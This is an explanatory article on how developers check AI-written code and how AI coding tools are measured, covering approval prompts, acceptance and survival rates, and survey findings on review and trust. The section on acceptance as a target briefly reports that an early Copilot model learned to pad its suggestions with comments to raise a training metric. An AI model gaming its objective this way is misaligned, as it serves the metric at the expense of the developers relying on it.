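# How developers check AI-written code, and how much time AI coding tools save them

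## AI coding tools and the points at which a person checks them

An AI coding assistant is any tool that uses a language model, an AI system that produces text, to write or change code for a software developer. Early versions of GitHub Copilot, which made such tools widely known, completed lines of code as the developer typed. Coding agents, a more independent type that spread quickly in 2025, carry out a task in many steps, editing files and running commands themselves.

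A company may say that its developers review everything its AI coding tools write, and that the tools make them faster. Inspecting the finished software can't confirm either claim, because code that someone read closely looks the same as code that nobody opened, and a finished project holds no record of how long it would have taken without AI. Testing the claim about speed requires comparing work done with the tools to work done without them. Before anyone can test the claim about review, they need to identify the points at which a person can check the work and define what "review" would mean at each one.

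### Completion, chat and agents

A completion tool works inside the developer's code editor. It guesses the rest of the line, or the next few lines, and shows the guess in grey; the developer presses a key to accept it or keeps typing to dismiss it. The developer therefore makes many small judgements, each taking a few seconds. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) summarises research by Barke and colleagues, who saw developers use such tools in two ways. Developers who knew what they wanted preferred short suggestions that they could check at a glance, while those without a clear plan, for instance when working with unfamiliar code, preferred longer ones as a starting point.

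With a chat tool, the developer describes a problem and gets back an explanation or a block of code. The model may have been given only a small part of the project, so the developer has to judge whether the answer fits, then copy any code into the project by hand.

With an agent, the developer no longer has to copy code over by hand. Robbes and colleagues describe an agent as a language model running in a loop. Given a task, the model outputs a request to use a tool, such as one that reads a file or runs a command. The software around the model, which engineers call the harness, carries out the request and adds the result to the model's next input. The loop repeats until the model signals that the task is done. The harness can pause before a sensitive step to get the developer's permission (an approval prompt), but the developer can also set it to accept every request automatically. The same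 agent can therefore work under step-by-step supervision or turn a bug report into a finished proposal without any supervision.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's own agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. A typical session had about four turns, and each user message set off around ten actions on average, sometimes more than a hundred. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. These percentages are approximate because a language model classified the decisions from transcripts. They also exclude runs without a person, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of use.

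In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 66% of AI users worked in coding agents and 63% in chatbots, so many must use both. Estimates of how common agents are vary by survey. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 90% of professional developers used one at work at least weekly between May and July 2026, and 68% daily. JetBrains sells programming tools, including agents, though it reweighted its roughly 15,000 responses to reduce the influence of its own customers. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), an April poll of 1,100 people, found that 59% used agents at work at all, up from 31% in the company's 2025 survey. Even among the poll's full-stack developers, who build both an application's user interface and its server side, only 51% used agents at least weekly.

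A few months of growth can hardly explain a gap that large. The wording of the questions might explain some of it. Stack Overflow offered a separate answer for people whose AI tools are not autonomous, and the JetBrains survey could have counted some of them as agent users. Who responded may also matter. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) cautions that respondents to Stack Overflow's annual survey choose to take part and mostly hear of it through the site itself.

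Public code gives a measure of how many projects use AI agents that doesn't depend on survey answers. Agents often leave a settings file in a project, or their name on a commit (a set of code changes saved to the project's history). Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, looked for these traces on the code-sharing site GitHub. They found them in 72% of some 12,800 projects created after late August 2025, against 26% of about 127,700 older ones. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) put the share of GitHub projects at 15 to 19% for mid-October 2025. Developers can switch the traces off, so the true figures are probably higher. However, a single settings file is enough to count a project as an adopter, however little code the agent wrote, and many of the newer projects are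 themselves about AI agents, which makes them a poor guide to software such as a bank's payment system.

In JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), professional developers estimated that agents had fully written about 47% of the code they produced in the previous month. This figure is rough because respondents picked ranges rather than exact numbers, and the averages for agent-written, AI-assisted and hand-written code add up to 112%.

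### One bug fix, from request to release

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, an online shop's monthly sales report for March leaves out the orders from the 31st, and a developer asks an agent to fix it.

The agent searches the project and finds the line that selects orders placed "before 31 March". It needs a clean test database to reproduce the fault, so it requests permission to run a command that empties the database and refills it with sample orders. The harness pauses and shows the developer an approval prompt with the text of the command. This prompt is the only checkpoint in this example that comes before the command takes effect.

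Next the agent changes "before 31 March" to "on or before 31 March". A completion tool would have shown the same edit as a suggestion to accept or dismiss. An agent may also ask the developer to approve each edit, or it may write directly to the file and leave the developer to check the change afterwards.

The developer then looks at the diff, the list of lines that the agent added and removed. Here it shows one changed line and a new test. A test is a small program that runs the code on a known input and compares the result with the right answer. This one creates an order dated 31 March and checks that the report includes it. It failed before the change and passes now, as a developer would want.

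The developer commits the change and opens a pull request, a proposed change that others can review before it is merged into the shared code. The project's server runs all the tests again, a colleague reads the diff and approves it, and the fix goes out with the next release.

In practice, changes do not always go through all of these checks. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. They recruited them through social media and a paid survey platform, so the sample does not represent developers at large. When reviewing code from agents, 56% said they inspect diffs, 38% said they rely on automated tests and 21% said they rely on another developer. About one in ten respondents to Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* worked in an organisation of one, and so had no colleague there to ask.

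In the shop's case every check took place, and the fix is still wrong. The shop records the time of each order as well as the date, and the program treats "31 March" as midnight at the start of that day, so an order placed at 3 p.m. that day still falls outside the report. The agent's test order had no time of day, so the program set it to midnight and the test passed.

### Accepting, understanding, verifying and approving

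The word "review" covers several different acts, and the shop's developer performed some of them and not others.

Accepting code means only keeping it, whether by pressing a key, leaving an agent's edit in place or merging a pull request. Understanding it means knowing what it does and why it works in this particular program. The developer and the colleague could both easily read "on or before 31 March", but they were missing a fact about how the shop stores its orders, which the diff didn't show.

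Verification is anything a developer does to find out whether code is right, such as reading, running or testing it. A developer can verify code without understanding it well. Someone who had never seen the code could have run the new report on the real March data, compared the total with the payment records and found the missing afternoon orders. A check can also pass when the code is wrong, as the agent's test did. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work by Dhanorkar and colleagues in which developers found unfamiliar agent-written code hard to review and sometimes took passing tests as evidence that it was correct. In Wu and colleagues' own survey, 51% of respondents had difficulty spotting problems in code that looked plausible. Respondents who found certain parts of supervising agents more demanding also tended to agree more strongly that they approved code they did not fully understand.

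In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, 48% of respondents said they trust AI output when they can easily verify it. This is often prudent, but output can look easier to verify than it is, as the sales report did. Deciding that a quick check is enough takes the same knowledge of the program that the person checking may lack.

Approving an action is separate from reviewing code, because an action can have effects that don't appear in the diff. If a settings file had pointed to the live database in the earlier example, the command that emptied the test database would have deleted the shop's real orders once the developer approved it. The diff would still have shown only one changed line and one new test, so even a careful reviewer could not have learned of the deletion from it. The same is true when an agent reads a file of passwords or sends data to an outside service.

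Wu and colleagues asked the same respondents how they reviewed agent-written code and how they handled agents' requests for approval. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share among the others was 67%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This measure is strict, since being lax about any one of seven action types was enough to count, and low-risk requests may need little attention. Respondents who inspected diffs were also less likely to approve four of the more dangerous types, including destructive commands, without close review. Still, knowing that a company reviews all the code is little help in judging what its agents did along the way. Only 20% of the respondents kept or audited logs of agent actions, the one place where the effects of those actions might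 show up later.

### Work as imagined and work as done

In safety research, a hazard is a condition that can lead to harm if nothing stops it, such as a settings file with the password to the live database in a folder that the agent can read. A safeguard is a check or limit meant to stop a hazard from becoming harm. One safeguard would be to give the agent a password that allows it to read orders but not delete them. An approval prompt is also a safeguard, but it protects the orders only if the developer reads the command before approving it.

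Hollnagel (2017) distinguishes work-as-imagined from work-as-done in *Can we ever imagine how work is done?*, a short article for people who work in air traffic safety. Work-as-imagined is how people assume, openly or not, that a job should be done, and work-as-done is how it is actually done. Hollnagel traces the distinction to French ergonomics of the 1950s. The company's rule that a colleague reads every line of every pull request is work-as-imagined. A colleague who opens a forty-file pull request at the end of the day, sees that the tests have passed and approves it is an example of work-as-done. Hollnagel adds that people's idea of the work always depends on their idea of the conditions. The rule assumes that the reviewer has enough time, but in the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code that agents produce.

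Hollnagel argues against blaming the tired colleague and treating the rule as the remedy. In his account, people usually write procedures away from the place of work, with incomplete and partly outdated information, and the gap between plan and practice helps show what the work requires. Hollnagel and Clay-Williams hold that the answer should never be to make the work match the plan. That seems too strong for a rule against deleting live data. It is sound advice for the forty-file pull request, because a sterner reminder to read every line would leave the reviewer with the same forty files.

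The gap also explains how reassuring and worrying survey answers can both be accurate. In Stack Overflow's April poll, 60% said they block agents from making unapproved changes to their systems. A developer who approves every prompt without reading it could truthfully give that answer. Of Wu and colleagues' respondents, 63% required approval or warnings before risky actions, and 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review, so at least a quarter must have done both.

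In a 2025 trial by the research group METR, experienced developers believed that AI had sped them up, but they took 19% longer with it. Hollnagel expects people to have less trouble forming a picture of their own work, since they are present when it departs from the plan and can correct themselves. Given the trial, that seems too hopeful, at least about speed. Developers may also misjudge how closely they read code, and the figures from Wu and colleagues rely on developers' own reports of this.

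## Reading acceptance figures from tool logs

Surveys depend on what developers remember and are willing to admit, but coding assistants also keep logs, which a company can read without asking anyone. A completion tool logs each suggestion it shows and each one the developer accepts. An agent logs the edits it proposes and the commands it runs. Dashboards turn these entries into acceptance figures. A high figure means that developers accepted much of what the tool offered. It doesn't show whether the code was good or whether anyone checked it. Accepting a suggestion produces the same log entry whether or not the developer has read the code.

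### What the tools count

Four measures come up repeatedly. Acceptance and retention started with completion tools, while survival and coding efficiency suit agents, which write and rewrite many lines before a developer commits anything.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | suggestions accepted ÷ suggestions shown |
| Retention after *t* minutes | accepted suggestions still unchanged after *t* minutes ÷ suggestions accepted |
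| Survival rate | agent's lines in the commit ÷ agent's lines present when it finished |
| Coding efficiency | agent's lines in the commit ÷ all lines the agent wrote along the way |

Suppose an agent writes 100 lines, a test fails, and the agent replaces 20 of them with 20 new ones. It has written 120 lines, of which 100 remain. The developer deletes 30 of those and commits the other 70. The survival rate is 70 out of 100, or 70%, and the coding efficiency is 70 out of 120, or 58%. Efficiency is lower because it also counts the 20 lines the agent replaced.

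Tools can differ in which suggestions they count in these formulas. Sourcegraph's *Cody metrics*, a handbook page about the company's own assistant, counts a suggestion as shown only if it stayed on screen for at least 750 milliseconds or the developer accepted it. If 100 suggestions appear, 40 of them disappear sooner than that because the developer is still typing, and the developer accepts 24, the acceptance rate is 40% under Sourcegraph's rule and 24% for a tool that counts all 100.

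The numerator of an acceptance rate varies too. GitHub counts code as accepted when a developer copies it with Copilot's Copy button, but not with Ctrl+C. It also includes agents' edits in its total for added lines but not for suggested lines, so dividing added lines by suggested lines to estimate an acceptance rate could give a figure above 100%.

Acceptance figures for agents usually count proposed edits. Swarmia's *Claude Code activity breakdown*, a help page from a company that sells analytics about engineering teams, defines the acceptance rate as the number of edits a user accepted divided by the number they accepted or rejected. It warns that an engineer could accept 200 lines on the way to a ten-line pull request, which can easily happen when an agent tries several approaches in turn. Anthropic's July 2025 documentation likewise noted that Claude Code's total of accepted lines did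 not track later deletions.

### Early evidence from Copilot

Research by GitHub staff is one reason acceptance rate is taken seriously as a measure. For *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022) emailed a survey to 17,420 users of Copilot's free technical preview and matched 2,047 responses to four weeks of logs. In that time, Copilot showed the average respondent 1,872 suggestions, of which the respondent accepted 504 (27%). Thirty seconds after acceptance, 329 of the 504 were still unchanged, and after ten minutes 241 (48%) were. The ten-minute figure rises to 76% if it also includes suggestions that the developer had altered by less than a third.

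Respondents also rated their agreement with twelve statements, including that they completed tasks faster with Copilot, and the researchers averaged the ratings into a productivity score. Of all the log measures, acceptance rate correlated most strongly with this score, at 0.24. The link is real but weak, since acceptance rate accounts for only about 6% of the variation in how productive people felt (0.24 squared). Retention after ten minutes had almost zero correlation with the score.

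The retention result surprised Ziegler and colleagues, who had reasoned that accepting a wrong suggestion wastes the developer's time, since it must be reviewed and then deleted. They suggested that a rough suggestion that gives the developer something to rework can be worth more than a perfect but obvious line. They also cautioned that a developer whose faulty tab key accepts 80% of suggestions will not become more productive, and that feeling productive is not the same as finishing sooner. METR's later trial illustrated the second point, because its developers misjudged their own speed.

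*Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) examined what programmers do between clicks. In the study, 21 programmers did a short coding task with Copilot, then watched a recording of their session and labeled each segment with what they had been doing or thinking. Checking suggestions took up 22.4% of the average session, more than any other activity, while writing new code took 14%.

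Some of the checking came after acceptance. Participants labelled 61 segments as "deferring thought", meaning that they accepted a suggestion without fully checking it and planned to return to it later. One reason was that Copilot showed suggestions in plain grey, and accepting one turned on the colours that make code easier to read. Another was that Copilot often offered code one line at a time, and a single line may make no sense until the next few arrive. Participants later edited 53% of the suggestions they had accepted without fully checking, compared with 18% of those they had checked first.

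Programmers who deferred checking a suggestion checked it immediately after accepting it in 53% of cases. When Mozannar and colleagues included that time, the average time spent checking a deferred suggestion rose from about 3 seconds to 15. A log that measures time only up to acceptance would therefore have missed most of the time spent checking these suggestions, and would have counted many as accepted before the programmer had decided about them. The study was small, the tasks took about twelve minutes, and more than half of the participants had never used Copilot, so the percentages could be quite different in ordinary work. Even so, programmers probably accept some code in order to read it there too.

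Mozannar and colleagues recommended counting the accepted suggestions that are still in the code after a period such as ten minutes. In Ziegler and colleagues' data, developers accepted 27% of the suggestions they saw, but only 13% were both accepted and unchanged ten minutes later. Retention had no relation to how productive people felt, but it is clearly better than acceptance for measuring how much of the tool's text developers ended up using.

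### How much of an agent's code reaches a commit

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest public record of how people work with agents. The Stanford researchers set no tasks and instead collected sessions from public GitHub projects whose developers had installed a tool from the company Entire. The tool saves the transcript of each agent session alongside the project's code, links it to the resulting commits, and identifies which committed lines came from the agent and which from a person. By September 2026, the researchers had almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 projects, with 229,000 user prompts and 2 million agent actions.

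Everyone in the data chose to record and publish their work, so the sample probably over-represents enthusiasts, and it excludes companies' private code. About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code, and 16% came from Entire's own project.

Baumann and colleagues sorted the sessions into three modes by who wrote the committed code:

- In 25.0% of sessions (human-only), people wrote all of it. The agent might have explained existing code, helped to find a bug or handled the commits.
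- In 33.9% (collaborative), the agent wrote some of it, but less than 99%.
- In 41.1% (vibe coding, a popular name for leaving the writing to the AI), the agent wrote at least 99%.

Vibe coding rose from under 20% of sessions in February 2026 to over 50% in the latest months.

To measure efficiency and survival, the researchers replayed every edit an agent had made, in order, and marked each line with its origin. They then compared the result with what the developer committed. They could do this only for the 47.7% of sessions that could be matched unambiguously to commits. Coding efficiency was 59.4% and survival was 65.4%. Developers deleted about 30% of what the agents wrote, and agents overwrote another 8%.

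A developer who deletes a line may have reused its idea elsewhere. The researchers checked 100 deletions by hand, and 92 had not reappeared in the commit in any form, so this does not change the figures much. A larger problem is that when a developer gives up on an agent's work entirely, there may be no commit and therefore no published record, so the true rates are probably lower.

The figures have also changed quickly. Efficiency was 44.3% in the first data release, in April 2026, and later papers such as *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) still quote it as 44%. Agents may well have improved by September. But over the same months the number of projects more than tripled and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 69%, so some of the increase could come from a change in who was taking part.

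In the Claude Code sessions, developers pushed back on the agent's work in 45.7% of turns and interrupted it in another 4.5%. Claude Code stopped to ask the user a question in only about 3% of turns.

Pushback here includes telling the agent that it has misunderstood, rejecting its work and reporting that something is broken, but also changing one's mind about what to build. A language model labelled the prompts and agreed with human judges 79% of the time on whether a prompt was pushback. The 45.7% figure is good evidence that people often steer their agents, but much weaker evidence of how often they catch a mistake in the code.

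### Better code or less scrutiny

More of the agent's code survived in vibe coding sessions, where the agent wrote nearly everything, than in collaborative sessions. Survival was 69.9% compared with 62.6%, and efficiency was 65.0% compared with 55.9%. Baumann and colleagues write that the agent's output may have suited the task better or that users may have looked at it less closely, so they don't call this a success.

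The two explanations have opposite implications for a company. Developers were right to leave the code alone if it was better, but if they looked less closely, the extra lines that survived include faults that a more careful reviewer would have removed. Like every measure in this family, the survival rate doesn't show which explanation is right, because it counts the lines that nobody removed without recording why they were kept.

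In SWE-chat, users pushed back about as often in vibe coding sessions as in the rest, which is some evidence that they were still paying attention. However, a user can report that a page won't load without having read the code behind it, and people who judge a program only by using it will keep faults they can't see. Vibe-coded commits introduced more security flaws per line, which fits with less scrutiny, though the kind of project might also explain that.

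Careful supervision can raise the survival rate of AI-written code. Some agents can present a plan to the user before they change any code. Presenting a plan made up only 0.1% of agents' actions, but it was the last action in 14.7% of the turns that users interrupted. A developer who stops a bad plan at that point never has to delete the code it would have produced, so their survival rate will be high, just like that of a colleague who commits whatever the agent writes.

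Code survival also doesn't measure how much the work cost. Vibe coding sessions cost a median of $2.71 in model use per 100 committed lines, compared with $0.92 for collaborative sessions.

Bad code may get replaced sooner, but it is hard to judge accepted code by how long it lasts, because the result can depend on the statistical method. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) tracked 854,139 lines from pull requests by people and by agents, merged into 215 projects. They compared how long the lines lasted under 88 combinations of reasonable measurement choices. Code from agents that a developer supervises, mostly Copilot, generally lasted longer than human code. The result for Devin, an agent that takes on whole tasks on its own, depended on the statistics. When the researchers treated every line as independent evidence, Devin's code changed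 sooner than human code in 15 of 22 analyses. When they accounted for the tendency of lines in the same project to change together, it did so in only 3, no more than when they shuffled the authorship labels at random.

The result also depends on which files are counted. Projects often contain copies of outside libraries, and updating one can replace thousands of lines at once. In an earlier study of the same projects, Rahman and colleagues found that later commits had modified 30.1% of the human-written lines when such files were excluded and 50.3% when they were included. Even an accurate count would not show why lines were changed or kept, because developers also change good code when they add features, and bad code can last for years if nobody looks at it.

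### Two developers with the same acceptance rate

Suppose two developers at the online shop, Mara and Tom, use the same agent for a week. The agent proposes 50 edits to each, and each accepts 40, so the dashboard shows an acceptance rate of 80% for both. The invented figures below show what a more detailed log could add.

| Log data | Mara | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Edits proposed | 50 | 50 |
| Edits accepted | 40 | 40 |
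| Accepted individually by the developer | 40 | 5 |
| Accepted automatically under a setting | 0 | 35 |
| Typical time to accept an edit by hand | 45 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Accepted edits that the developer tested or changed within ten minutes | 24 | 2 |
| Survival rate at commit | 62% | 96% |

The most telling item is who made the decision. Tom rejected ten edits on Monday, grew tired of the prompts and switched on automatic acceptance, so he never made a decision about 35 of his 40. Some tools already log this. In an article for the software company Elastic, Niemi notes that Claude Code's logs separate actions the user approved from those that went through automatically. Anthropic's documentation for Cowork, another of its products, lists separate log values for a one-time choice by the user, a permanent choice and an automatic decision based on a setting. An acceptance rate that combines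 these partly measures how people have configured their tools.

The time before acceptance is useful but easy to misread. Two seconds is too short to understand a forty-line edit, but Mozannar and colleagues' participants often accepted code quickly and read it afterwards, so a fair comparison has to include what developers did after accepting. Mara tested or changed 24 of her accepted edits within ten minutes, and Tom did so for two of his. Together with the automatic approvals, this makes it fairly clear that Mara was the one checking the code.

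Judging by the rest of the log, Mara's 62% survival rate is more likely the result of her checking, since she found things to fix, than a sign that she was struggling. Survival alone would have misleadingly suggested that she was, and that Tom, at 96%, was getting excellent code from his agent. Their tasks are still worth comparing, because Tom's code may have needed less correction if he spent the week on routine text changes while Mara worked on payments.

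This method works better for confirming that someone checked than for showing that they didn't. Mara might read a diff on her second screen, run the report in a separate window or think about the problem on a walk, and none of that would appear in the agent's log. Tang and colleagues searched 20,574 agent sessions for signs that developers and agents were at odds, but left out cases in which a developer silently rejected the output or edited the code directly, because chat logs don't capture those. A third developer could accept everything at once and then read every line in the pull request that evening, and her agent log would look just like Tom's.

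### Acceptance as a target

All these figures become less informative once someone tries to raise them. Ziegler and colleagues gave an example with their own measure, the acceptance rate. A company could cut each of its tool's suggestions in half and show the second half only after the user accepts the first. If users previously accepted 27 out of 100 suggestions, they would now accept both halves of those 27, making 54 acceptances, and still reject the other 73 once each. The acceptance rate would rise from 27% to 43% (54 out of 127), but the developers would end up with the same code.

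In *The road to better completions*, GitHub explains that it originally tuned Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour a large number of short, simple suggestions. A closing bracket, for example, is easy to accept but saves almost no work. GitHub therefore added other goals, including the number of characters that users accept and keep. An early version of the new model learned in training to make its suggestions longer by padding the code with comments, and GitHub had to penalise it for that.

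GitHub's targets applied to a model, but a manager who sets one for staff should expect the same kind of result, because developers already have ways to raise the figure. A developer who needs more accepted lines can accept everything and delete the surplus later, which would not have lowered the total that Anthropic described in 2025. With Copilot, pressing the Copy button a few times would be enough. Anthropic's current dashboard for Claude Code shows a leaderboard of top contributors, ranked by how much they use the tool, next to its acceptance figures. The leaderboard is not an acceptance target, but it could easily give people the impression that more is better.

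A company that rewarded developers for high acceptance or survival rates would encourage them to check less and put honest developers at a disadvantage. Mara's acceptance rate falls each time she rejects a faulty edit, and her survival rate falls each time she deletes a bad line before committing. Tom can meet either target by leaving every edit in place. Survival is somewhat harder to inflate than acceptance because the code has to reach a commit, but he could still commit everything the agent wrote and repair it in the next commit.

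## Finding out how much generated code developers review

Tool logs don't record much of the checking developers do, so most estimates come from asking them. The published answers range from about one in five to three in four. Much of that variation comes from differences in how researchers worded the question and whom they asked.

### Sonar's 48%

The most quoted figure is the headline claim in Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026) that 48% of developers always check AI-assisted code before committing it. Sonar sells software for checking code. The report draws on an online survey of 1,149 people from October 2025. Respondents wrote code or managed developers, and all had used AI at work within the past year.

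Sonar didn't ask how often people check. It asked how far they agreed with a statement that they always check such code before committing it:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Completely agree | 48% |
| Somewhat agree | 27% |
| Neither agree nor disagree | 11% |
| Somewhat disagree | 11% |
| Completely disagree | 3% |

The headline includes only the people who agreed completely. Adding those who agreed somewhat brings the total to 75%, and only 14% disagreed. It is hard to know what people mean when they "somewhat" agree that they "always" check the code, since they might check most commits or just glance at all of them.

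Elsewhere in the report, Sonar counts both complete and partial agreement. It reports that 61% of respondents agree that AI often produces code that looks correct but isn't reliable, although fewer than 20% agreed completely. If Sonar had counted the answers about checking the same way, its headline figure would have been 75%.

Sonar applied the same strict rule when it claimed that 96% of developers "don't fully trust" AI code to work correctly. Only 4% completely agreed that they trust it, and Sonar put everyone else in the 96%. Each of the other four answers drew between 17% and 31% of respondents, so the 96% includes at least 17% of respondents who said they somewhat trust the code. Many careful developers would hesitate to agree completely with the same statement about a colleague's code.

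In answer to another question, 95% said they put at least some effort into reviewing, testing and correcting AI output. A journalist could quote the survey accurately and make developers look careless or careful, depending on whether they chose 48%, 75% or 95%.

The lower figure suits Sonar's business, because Sonar's *Developer Survey report*, a web page that summarises the results, lists "inconsistent verification" as a key finding and then offers Sonar's own product as the solution. Sonar also recruited partly from its customers. In a forum post, *Results from the 2026 State of Code Developer Survey are here!*, it thanked the many members of its user community who had taken part. People who already use a code checker may check more than most, so this could have pushed the figure up. Sonar published the full breakdown, so anyone can recalculate the headline figure.

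The 75% may also be too high because people tend to agree with any statement in a survey. For that reason, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) avoided agree-or-disagree questions when they surveyed pull request reviewers for *Plausible Is Not Enough*.

### Reading every line

Asking developers about a specific act leaves less room for interpretation than asking whether they "check" code. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 116 people in Bangladesh, mostly software engineers, about how they read AI-generated code. Of these, 25.0% said they thoroughly read every line before running it, 44.8% read the code but expected to miss subtle errors, and 30.2% skimmed it or ran it straight away. The share who review generated code is therefore 25% or about 70%, depending on whether the middle group counts.

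Of the 41 respondents with at least eight years of programming experience, 21 (51%) read every line thoroughly, compared with 8 of the 72 (11%) with less experience. A difference between two surveys may therefore come from how experienced their respondents were, which is worth checking before concluding that habits have changed or that developers in one country are more careful than those in another.

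In METR's 2025 trial, 75% of the developers said they read every line of AI-generated code. They were experienced developers who had contributed to their large, mature open-source projects for five years on average, so they knew the code well and would have to deal with any mistakes. METR's wording was also easier to satisfy, because developers could read the code after running it, whereas Latif and colleagues' answer required them to read it first. The 75% is self-reported, and the trial's screen recordings show that developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output.

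Latif and colleagues also watched 14 developers build a small web application with their own AI tools, in sessions of 45 to 60 minutes. They name three who read every generated file before running anything, and two who judged the program almost entirely by how it looked on screen. One of those two stopped the agent when its reasoning went wrong, but he couldn't find a small bug in the finished code. Another developer accepted code he had doubts about because he had already paid for it (AI companies often charge by the amount of text a model processes) and planned to fix any bugs later.

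These sessions make it more believable that developers review generated code unevenly, as the survey suggests. They can't show whether anyone's survey answers were accurate, because the survey was anonymous and the researchers recruited the 14 session participants separately.

Nearly all the survey respondents (99.1%) had at some point accepted AI code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. Those who said they read the code more carefully reported this less often (a correlation of −0.53). That is a fairly strong correlation, especially as careful readers might also notice more of the bugs they had let through, which would weaken the link. But both measures are self-reported, and people who see themselves as conscientious may give favourable answers to both questions.

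### One task instead of a habit

For *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty asked scientists who program, mostly at American universities, about one specific task they had used AI for rather than about their habits. The scientists, surveyed in the summer of 2025, described the task and how they decided that the result was acceptable. O'Brien and colleagues then sorted 506 of these accounts by the methods people mentioned. The table compares the results with those from Bangladesh, where respondents ticked the methods they use from a list.

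| Method | Bangladeshi survey (list of usual methods) | Scientists (own words, one task) |
|---|---|---|
| Running the code | 73.3% | 52.8% |
| Reading it or tracing its logic | 66.4% | 19.4% |
| Automated tests | 26.7% | 2.8% |
| Review by another person | 20.7% | 2.0% |

Scientists write different software from professional developers, often for a single analysis, and most of this group used ChatGPT. But when asked about their general practice, 28.7% of the same scientists said they regularly used unit tests (small automated tests of individual parts of a program) and 33.6% said they regularly used code review. Both figures were under 3% in their accounts of a single task.

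Some of that drop comes from the method. People leave things out when they write only a sentence or two, and O'Brien and colleagues counted only what each account stated. If someone wrote only that they had looked at the finished plot, the researchers didn't count that person as having run the code, though the person must have run it to get the plot. The figures for a single task are therefore a minimum, and the figures from a list are probably too high, since a list reminds people of everything they have ever done. For tests and colleague review, the gap is wide enough that forgetting to mention them seems unlikely to explain all of it.

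Studies also differ in what they count as checking. Määttä, Arif and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?*, note that some researchers ask whether developers verify code, while others ask whether they assess or inspect it. In their survey of 163 software professionals in Finland, they used "validation" for anything a person does to become more confident that the code matches their intent. This includes asking the AI whether its code is correct, if the answer reassures the developer. Wu and colleagues instead asked agent users about "careful" review.

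Even a respondent with a perfect memory has to average over very different kinds of work. In Sonar's survey, 88% said their team or company used AI for prototypes and experiments, and 58% said the same of business-critical or mission-critical software. In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, developers who used AI did so mainly to write code in areas they knew well (67%), and much less often to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems (20%). A developer might read every line of a change to the payment system and none of a script that draws one chart. Neither "always" nor "never" would be an accurate answer for that developer, and reviewing the chart script less closely may be sensible.

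### Trust

Figures on trust don't measure checking, though people often cite them as if they did, and they vary even more with the wording of the question. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) reports that in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 33% of developers trusted the accuracy of AI tools and 46% distrusted it. DORA, a Google Cloud research programme that studies software teams, surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals the same year. According to TechTarget (2025), 70% of them trusted AI output "somewhat", "a lot" or "a great deal", while 30% trusted it "a little" or "not at all". Many of those who answered "somewhat" would probably have picked a neutral or mildly distrustful answer in Stack Overflow's survey.

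Comparisons between years are no safer. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) opened with the news that trust was falling. A year later, Stack Overflow announced that more than 87% of respondents had some level of trust in AI output, up from 31%. In between, it had changed the answers people could choose. The 87% in 2026 consists of these groups:

- 48.0% trust the output when they can easily verify it.
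- 16.3% trust it for low-risk tasks only.
- 16.3% trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions.
- 6.6% trust it for many tasks, including important decisions.

Someone who trusts AI only with low-risk tasks could easily have chosen "distrust" in 2025. Counting only the last two groups gives 23%, which would have supported a headline about falling trust. Developers may really have come to trust AI more that year, as the models improved a great deal, but these two surveys can't show by how much.

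TechTarget's figures for DORA's previous survey, in 2024, have a similar problem. They count 39.2% of respondents as low-trust and 87.9% as high-trust. These percentages add up to 127%, so at least one answer must have been counted in both groups. The figures therefore can't support a claim that trust fell from 88% to 70%.

None of these numbers measures how much code developers read. For example, a developer who trusts output that is easy to verify may verify all of it, or may just feel reassured that they could verify it.

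### People who review pull requests

Rahman, Alam and colleagues asked 239 pull request reviewers the same questions about changes written by people and changes written mainly by AI. The respondents came from 31 countries, and 78% had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests.

Nearly two thirds of respondents (64.9%) started with less trust in AI-written changes than in human-written ones, and 61.1% required more evidence before approving them. If part of a change was probably fine but they couldn't verify it in time, 19.4% would block a human's change until someone resolved the doubt, while 43.9% would block an AI-written one.

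Reviewers reported using about three methods on average whether or not AI wrote the code, but the mix changed. For AI-written code, the share who ran or inspected tests when checking difficult logic rose from 52.1% to 65.0%, and the share who rewrote some of it themselves doubled to about 20%. The share who asked for clarification fell from 70.9% to 50.0%, perhaps because the person who gave the agent its instructions often can't explain the code.

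For AI-written code, 55.2% of reviewers said that reasoning through all the critical cases themselves was what most often convinced them they had verified a change enough, compared with 28.5% for human-written code. Yet fewer reviewers said they mentally simulate difficult AI-written code (46.2%) than difficult human-written code (56.4%). The questions covered slightly different situations, so the answers don't contradict each other, but they are a reason not to assume that reviewers follow the standard they state.

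An experiment supports this. Singh and colleagues, as summarised by Rahman, Alam and colleagues, asked 385 developers whether to accept proposed code revisions and varied the label naming the author. Labelling a revision as AI-written had no clear effect on their decisions. They accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. Reviewers may intend to be stricter with AI-written code and still let as many faults through.

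### What each kind of check misses

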